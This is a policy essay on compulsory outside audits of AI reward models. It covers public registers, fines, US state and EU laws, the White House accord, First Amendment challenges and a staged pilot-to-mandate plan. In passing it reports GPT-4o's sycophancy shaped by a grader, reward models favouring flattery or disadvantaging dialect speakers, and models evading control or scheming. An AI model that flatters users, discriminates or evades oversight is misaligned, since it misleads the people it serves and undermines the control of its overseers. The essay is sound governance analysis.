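The two graders score flattery differently, and the combined row shows that the flattering answer still comes out slightly ahead. The table includes a row for dialect so that readers don't mistake a missing test for a clean result. The last column shows which results no longer describe the graders in use. A real summary should also report how reliably each grader recognises better answers and link to the auditor's description of its methods.

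Every summary should go into one public, machine-readable register run by the regulator, so that a researcher could download in a minute what took Gerchick's team hundreds of hours to assemble. Each entry would have a permanent address and list the products trained with that version of the grader. Nobody could delete or replace an entry, and corrections would appear beside the original, so a result of 0.70 would remain visible after a later audit reported 0.85.

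### Finding breaches without complaints

The register can also show which developers have failed to file. Every covered developer would have to file by a fixed date, even if it believed that none of its components needed an audit, in which case its entry would record that belief. Failing to file would itself be a breach, whereas in New York a missing audit does not prove one. There are so few frontier developers that the regulator could check for missing entries in an afternoon.

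At least two trained people should review each report separately, using the same written checklist, before they compare findings. The regulator should also have a second auditor repeat some of the tests. If ten developers each file four reports a year and the second auditor reruns the tests from eight of the 40, chosen at random, each developer has about a 61% chance of having at least one report retested. The regulator should publish how many reports it checked and what faults it found, so that people can spot weak enforcement before another public body has to investigate it.

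Complaints would still be useful from people with inside knowledge of the system. An engineer may know that the developer left a grader off its list, and a data labeller may have instructions that contradict the filing. The regulator needs a confidential channel for such people, with staff who can understand their complaints. It should also test that channel regularly, as the state auditors did with the city's hotline.

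The largest fines should be for false statements and for hiding a component. Late filings need only a smaller daily fine, but it should still cost the developer more than the audit. Developers should not be fined for honestly reporting a bias, because such fines would give them a reason to want weak tests. Instead, when a gap exceeds the legal threshold, the developer should have a set period, perhaps 60 days, to file an explanation of what it has changed or why it has changed nothing. That explanation would appear in the register next to the result.

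For a developer in a hurry to release a model, delay may matter more than any fine. The law could prohibit developers from releasing a new model until they have filed the audits of the graders used to train it. The regulator would also need a deadline for confirming that the filing is complete, perhaps ten working days, so that slow processing could not delay a release indefinitely. This confirmation would not be an approval of the results, and developers should not be allowed to advertise it as one.

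## Whether to make the audits compulsory

Filing deadlines, fines and a bar on release all depend on a law that requires the audit. As of December 2026, no law appears to require AI developers to let outsiders test what their reward models favour. Illinois comes closest. From 2028 it will make the largest developers hire outside auditors, but those auditors will check precautions against disasters, not whether reward models favour flattery.

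### What the law already requires

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers above the same revenue and compute thresholds as California's frontier AI law. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and hire a third party each year to audit whether they followed it and complied with that part of the Act.

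The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Political slant and worse answers for speakers of one dialect fall far outside this definition, and the Act does not name any attributes or reward models.

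An Illinois auditor might still get to see a reward model, because the Act grants access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. If a developer promised in its framework to check that training does not reward deceiving its staff, the auditor would need to see the reward model to confirm that the developer had done so. But a developer that wants to keep its reward model private can leave that promise out of its framework.

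Some of the Act's rules would suit an attribute audit well. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking, but it must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. But the developer still chooses the auditor, which was the main weakness of the old system in Gujarat.

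Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts Illinois's penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A moderately thorough frontier audit could cost about as much as the first fine. A fine of that size would be a weak deterrent in New York City, where few employers had reason to expect one. But there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, and they are famous, so anyone could notice if one of them had published no report.

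California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act impose no equivalent duty. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that both generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. Advocates had pushed for outside audits in both states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but neither law kept the requirement.

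California had come close in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a broader bill that included yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports his objection that the bill set stringent standards by model size without adequately considering whether systems were used in high-risk settings. His objection concerned the bill's scope more than its audits, so it doesn't fully explain why the later bills lost their audit requirements, though fear of another veto may have played a part in California.

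Newsom has since approved two laws that prepare for audits without requiring any. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from doing a "covered" audit, meaning one needed to comply with state law. An attribute audit would count only if another law required it. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. (The coalition campaigns for these laws and advised on the wording in Illinois.)

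The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering reward models. Providers of general-purpose models have to document how they trained the model and what they designed it to optimise for, and give this to regulators on request. A reward model is about the most literal statement of what a model is trained to optimise for. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, or appoint independent experts to do it, and to fine companies that refuse access. It could probably ask about a reward model, but it doesn't have to, and the Act doesn't list attributes to test.

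The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act calls for companies to use outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Harmful manipulation is one of the listed risks, so an evaluator might examine extreme flattery, though normally in the finished model rather than the reward model.

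US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill in September 2025 under which the Department of Energy, rather than private auditors, would test the most advanced AI systems. OpenAI, which supported the two California audit laws, has urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. Such rules would presumably cover a model's ability to help build a weapon, but not its tendency to flatter users.

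### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved.

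The companies agreed on dates at a meeting in December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later, by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

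President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, so a company that missed a date would break a public promise but not the law. However, the text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into legislation.

The accord's priorities are hacking, biological and chemical threats, so an auditor could do everything it requires without examining a reward model. But it also calls for monitoring alignment during training, which gives an ambitious auditor a reason to request the reward models, though it doesn't oblige the company to provide them.

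### What became of Colorado's law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is a second example of regulating algorithms used in hiring, and it also covered housing, lending and education. Developers had to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and disclose how they had trained their systems (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Companies using the systems had to carry out impact assessments, but the Act did not require an outside auditor.

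Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed the law, and in August 2025 legislators delayed its start to June 2026. xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the suit two weeks later. HR Dive (2026) reports that a judge then granted a joint request to suspend enforcement.

In May, Polis signed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It keeps transparency and documentation duties and adds consumer rights, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it drops impact assessments. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who introduced the original law, told CBS News that it was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been ahead of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill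 to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

The replacement has one provision worth copying, which voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of automated decisions (Holland & Knight, 2026). A law on reward models could similarly stop a developer from passing its liability to the firm that sold it the reward model.

Colorado's original duties never took effect, so no one knows whether they would have reduced discrimination. Their history does show that a broad duty is vulnerable to opposition before anyone has complied with it. For two years, opponents could describe the burden they expected, while supporters had no working example to point to.

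### Five options for a legislature

A legislature could do nothing. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, took roughly this view in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records it as asking the government to let industry assess itself. The GPT-4o episode gives this position some support, since OpenAI withdrew the flattering version within days though no law required it. But users couldn't see a reward model's small penalty for dialect the way they could see the flattery. Discrimination law would still apply to harmful decisions. That is a fair answer to concerns about hiring and lending, but a poor one when a chatbot explains a tax form slightly less well to some users.

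Voluntary audits, the approach of the White House accord, let methods improve before a law prescribes them. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of outside review, so a company can start small. Apollo Research points out that outside testing before release has become largely standard practice, although two years earlier it was unclear whether it would catch on. The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, told NTIA that voluntary evaluations were not enough. When audits are voluntary, a developer can decline a test it expects to fail. Defenders of voluntary audits can reply that customers will demand better ones, but customers can do so only if they know which tests are missing.

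The third possibility is a legal duty to test and disclose without an outside auditor. The Business Software Alliance told NTIA that it favoured mandatory impact assessments by developers and by the companies that use their systems. A developer's staff know its reward models best, and no confidential information has to leave the company. But the company would be testing its own work, as OpenAI was when it missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. This problem is less serious for reward models than it would be elsewhere, because a regulator can rerun the developer's test on a saved copy of the model.

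GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, recommended to NTIA that developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) should have to undergo outside audits of their models and governance, before and after release. If a legislature required only the model audits, auditors would examine the model that people use. They wouldn't need the developer's training secrets, and the law wouldn't have to define a grader. But tests of the finished model can miss faults, and often can't explain the faults they find. A supporter of model-only audits could argue that the developer should find the cause once the auditor has found the fault. That works for flattery, which tests can detect, but it does little about faults the tests miss.

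Nobody appears to have proposed the last option, compulsory outside attribute audits of reward models, in this form. The closest is Apollo, which wants outsiders to inspect reward models as a standard part of frontier safety and asks policymakers to start thinking about how. But Apollo is focused on scheming, and it hasn't drafted a legal requirement.

Compulsory audits could find biases in reward models at low cost, before they shape a product, and could find some that the public never would. But a sceptic can fairly say that nobody has shown that frontier reward models contain harmful biases that survive into released models. Compulsory audits would then require the most sensitive access of the five options for the least certain benefit. Supporters can answer that the evidence is missing because outsiders have no access, so the objection is partly circular. However, this only justifies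 getting enough access to find out, which a legislature can arrange without imposing a permanent duty on every developer.

### When the state picks the attributes

When a government lists the attributes an audit must test, it is also saying what it thinks an AI system should ignore. This matters a lot for politics, though hardly at all for length or stray spaces.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a dogma that models should not favour. The order covers only federal purchasing, so companies can still sell other models to everyone else. A second order, in December 2025, criticised state laws for requiring companies "to embed ideological bias within models", singled out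 Colorado's, and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

When the Justice Department joined xAI's suit the following April, one of its officials said that laws of this kind make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (Justice Department, 2026). Colorado's law had exempted systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and the department called this exemption a licence to discriminate.

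Within two years, one government wrote an exception for diversity into its AI rules and another named diversity as a bias to remove. A regulator with the power to demand corrections for political slant would be useful to either government. Those corrections could also affect models' answers well beyond the topics the regulator tested, as happened when Gaebler and colleagues changed the political rewards for their models.

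A law could let auditors measure political slant but forbid the regulator to set a limit or order a change. That would only partly help, because federal agencies now have to consider neutrality when they buy AI, and a developer could lose contracts over a published figure even if the audit law set no limit. A US law should probably leave political slant off the compulsory list at first and let developers test for it voluntarily.

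Race and sex raise a different legal question. The Justice Department argues that Colorado's law compelled discrimination because it made companies liable for disparate impact, meaning unequal results between groups even where nobody intended them. On that theory, a company has to treat people differently to equalize results. A counterfactual pair instead tests whether the stated race alone changes the preferred answer. A company would fix that by treating both users alike, which is hard to describe as forced discrimination. The dialect test is more vulnerable to the argument, since a grader can work less well for African American Language without responding to anyone's stated race.

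### Whether an audit is compelled speech

xAI's main argument against Colorado rests on the First Amendment, and it applies to reward models almost directly. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls the ranking of answers by people or reward models, and the writing of rubrics to guide it, "editorial decision-making". One developer might reward blunt answers on sensitive subjects and another might penalise them, much as two newspapers would print different columns. If courts accept the comparison, a state that orders a developer to change its reward model is in the position of a state editing a newspaper.

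An audit requirement would not by itself force a company to change its reward model. But Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) points out that the complaint also attacks the duty to disclose how a company reduces bias. A company could therefore still challenge an audit requirement that left its reward model unchanged.

The best guide to how courts will treat disclosure is another xAI case, against a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. A district court refused to block the law, reasoning that it probably concerns commercial speech because it helps people choose between models, according to a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A public summary of an attribute audit would also help people choose. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends the California law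 on similar grounds, arguing that large developers control what the public can learn about how these systems work.

That reasoning may not survive appeal. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) the Center for AI and Digital Policy expected a decision before the end of 2026. In 2024 that court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech. A table of reward gaps looks more like a fact about a product than a company's opinion of hate speech does, but a figure for "political bias" is somewhere in between.

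The Institute for Law & AI stresses that the wording of a requirement matters more here than many policymakers assume. For graders, the safest wording would require the developer to publish the measurements and method under the auditor's name, without having to agree that any gap is a fault. Requiring a confidential filing with a regulator instead would probably be even easier to defend.

### Immature standards, cost and false assurance

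In response to a 2023 consultation, several business groups told NTIA that compulsory audits were premature. The HR Policy Association, which represents large employers, said that mature and accepted standards for measuring bias did not yet exist. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association called outside audits an immature way to find bias. Better methods, such as double rewriting, have appeared since. But before fines depend on audit results, a standard still has to settle disagreements like the one between Elle and Fulay's group over political slant.

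Waiting for standards also has a drawback, because auditors can't develop good tests for systems they never see. Apollo describes the same problem for training-run assessments, where developers hesitate to give access to assessors with unproven methods, but the assessors need access to prove them.

The Business Software Alliance opposed California's two audit laws, arguing that a state system would add to a patchwork while national and international standards were still developing. Illinois has a reasonable answer, which is to let its agency designate a federal law or guidance document and count developers that meet it as complying with the state Act. The federal rules must require outside audits at least roughly as strict as the state's, so companies can avoid duplicate work but can't use a weaker federal rule to avoid the audit.

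Cost is a weaker objection for frontier developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars", a tiny share of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The same expense could ruin a small company, which is a good reason to keep the threshold. Delay could cost a large developer more than the fees, but Apollo expects its assessments to run alongside training instead of after it. Most of an attribute audit could also run during training, except for checks on graders added near the end.

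False assurance is a more serious problem than either, because a popular law can make it worse. The more people have heard that AI systems must pass an official audit, the more a clean result will reassure them, whatever the auditor tested. Since a reward model can pass while the finished system still flatters users, a compulsory audit should include at least a short test of the finished system for each attribute it covers, and the public summary should show the two results side by side.

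### Employers who gave up their tools

Companies can also respond to an audit law by dropping whatever it covers. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that some New York City employers had stopped using AI hiring tools to avoid the audits, even though the city had taken no enforcement action. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, said clients had told him this. Some worried that they would see fewer diverse candidates, because firms in private equity and investment banking had often recruited through alumni networks and word of mouth.

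This evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one lawyer describing unnamed clients, and nobody has counted the employers involved or compared their hiring before and after. The story is plausible, though, and it matches the account of the one employer that told Wright and colleagues it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. Applicants lost out if the abandoned tools were fairer than the people who replaced them, which the missing audits might have shown.

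Frontier developers can't easily give up graders, since they need some way to decide which answers to reinforce. But they could switch to a method outside the legal definition, such as direct preference optimisation if the law named only reward models. They could also drop individual reward signals. Sometimes that would be an improvement, as with the user-rating signal that probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. But a developer might equally drop a reward meant to improve answers for dialect speakers, to avoid questions about how well it works. A regulator should ask developers to report the signals they remove as well as those they add.

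### A duty in three stages

A legislature can change its choice among the five options over time. It could begin with voluntary pilots, move to reporting, and require outside audits only if the first two stages supply the evidence that is now missing.

| Stage | What happens | What would justify starting it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | Outside auditors test retired graders | The biases in open reward models, and the lack of public evidence about frontier ones |
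| Reporting | Developers test their current graders and file the results with a regulator | Auditors in the pilots can predict how trained models behaved |
| Compulsory outside audits | Assigned auditors test current graders | Enough auditors pass competence tests, and the filings reveal serious gaps or unreliable self-testing |

Apollo suggests using outdated training runs for pilot audits because leaks would do less harm. It distinguishes training data, which is valuable mainly in bulk, from secrets such as an algorithmic detail that someone can pass on in a sentence. A developer can limit how much data leaves its computers, but it can't stop an auditor from remembering such a detail. If the audit covers a retired reward model, the detail is at least out of date.

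Another advantage of retired graders is that the models they trained already exist. An auditor can examine the graders, predict which attributes became more common during training, and then check those predictions by comparing the models from before and after. The graders behind the April 2025 GPT-4o update would make a very good test case, if OpenAI still has them. The auditor should receive them unlabelled among several others, because the outcome of that update is well known.

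Suppose the pilots cover six sets of graders and five attributes each, and about half of the 30 attributes became more common. An auditor guessing at random would get 20 or more right only about 5% of the time, while an auditor with 80% accuracy would do so about 97% of the time. Attributes from the same training run are not fully independent, so a real pilot should be somewhat larger. If auditors can't do better than guessing, or if testing the finished models reveals everything that auditing the graders does, the legislature should require audits of finished systems instead.

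Pilot audits can be voluntary, but developers should immediately be required to keep their graders, settings and a sample of training records, because auditors can't examine what a company has deleted. The law should also bar the regulator from fining a developer for biases found in a pilot, provided the developer fixes any grader still in use that has the same bias.

In the reporting stage, developers would run a standard set of tests themselves and file the results confidentially. The regulator would rerun a random share of them. This stage would need only a few competent staff, raise fewer free-speech problems than publication, and show for the first time how large the gaps are across the industry. If the gaps are small and the developers' figures prove accurate, reporting may be enough. Large gaps that developers leave unrepaired, or figures that the regulator can't reproduce, would justify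 the third stage.

That stage also requires at least several auditors who have identified planted biases in test graders, as described earlier, so that they can be assigned at random. The regulator should then have pairs of them examine the same real grader separately. It shouldn't expect perfect agreement, because two auditors who each independently find a given bias 90% of the time will agree on whether it is present only 82% of the time. Two who each find it 70% of the time will agree 58% of the time, so requiring about 75% agreement would separate the stronger pairs from the weaker ones reasonably well.

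Under existing laws, Illinois's first outside audits begin in 2028, and California's register of auditors opens by January 2029. Pilots could run in 2027 and reporting in 2028, so 2029 would be the earliest sensible date for compulsory audits of reward models.

A staged law may never leave its first stage. Colorado postponed the duties in its law, then replaced them before they applied to anyone. An automatic start date would prevent this but could force audits on developers before any auditor was ready. A better safeguard is to require the regulator to decide by a fixed date whether the evidence justifies the next stage. It should also have to publish its reasons and the pilot results, so that a refusal to proceed can at least be challenged.
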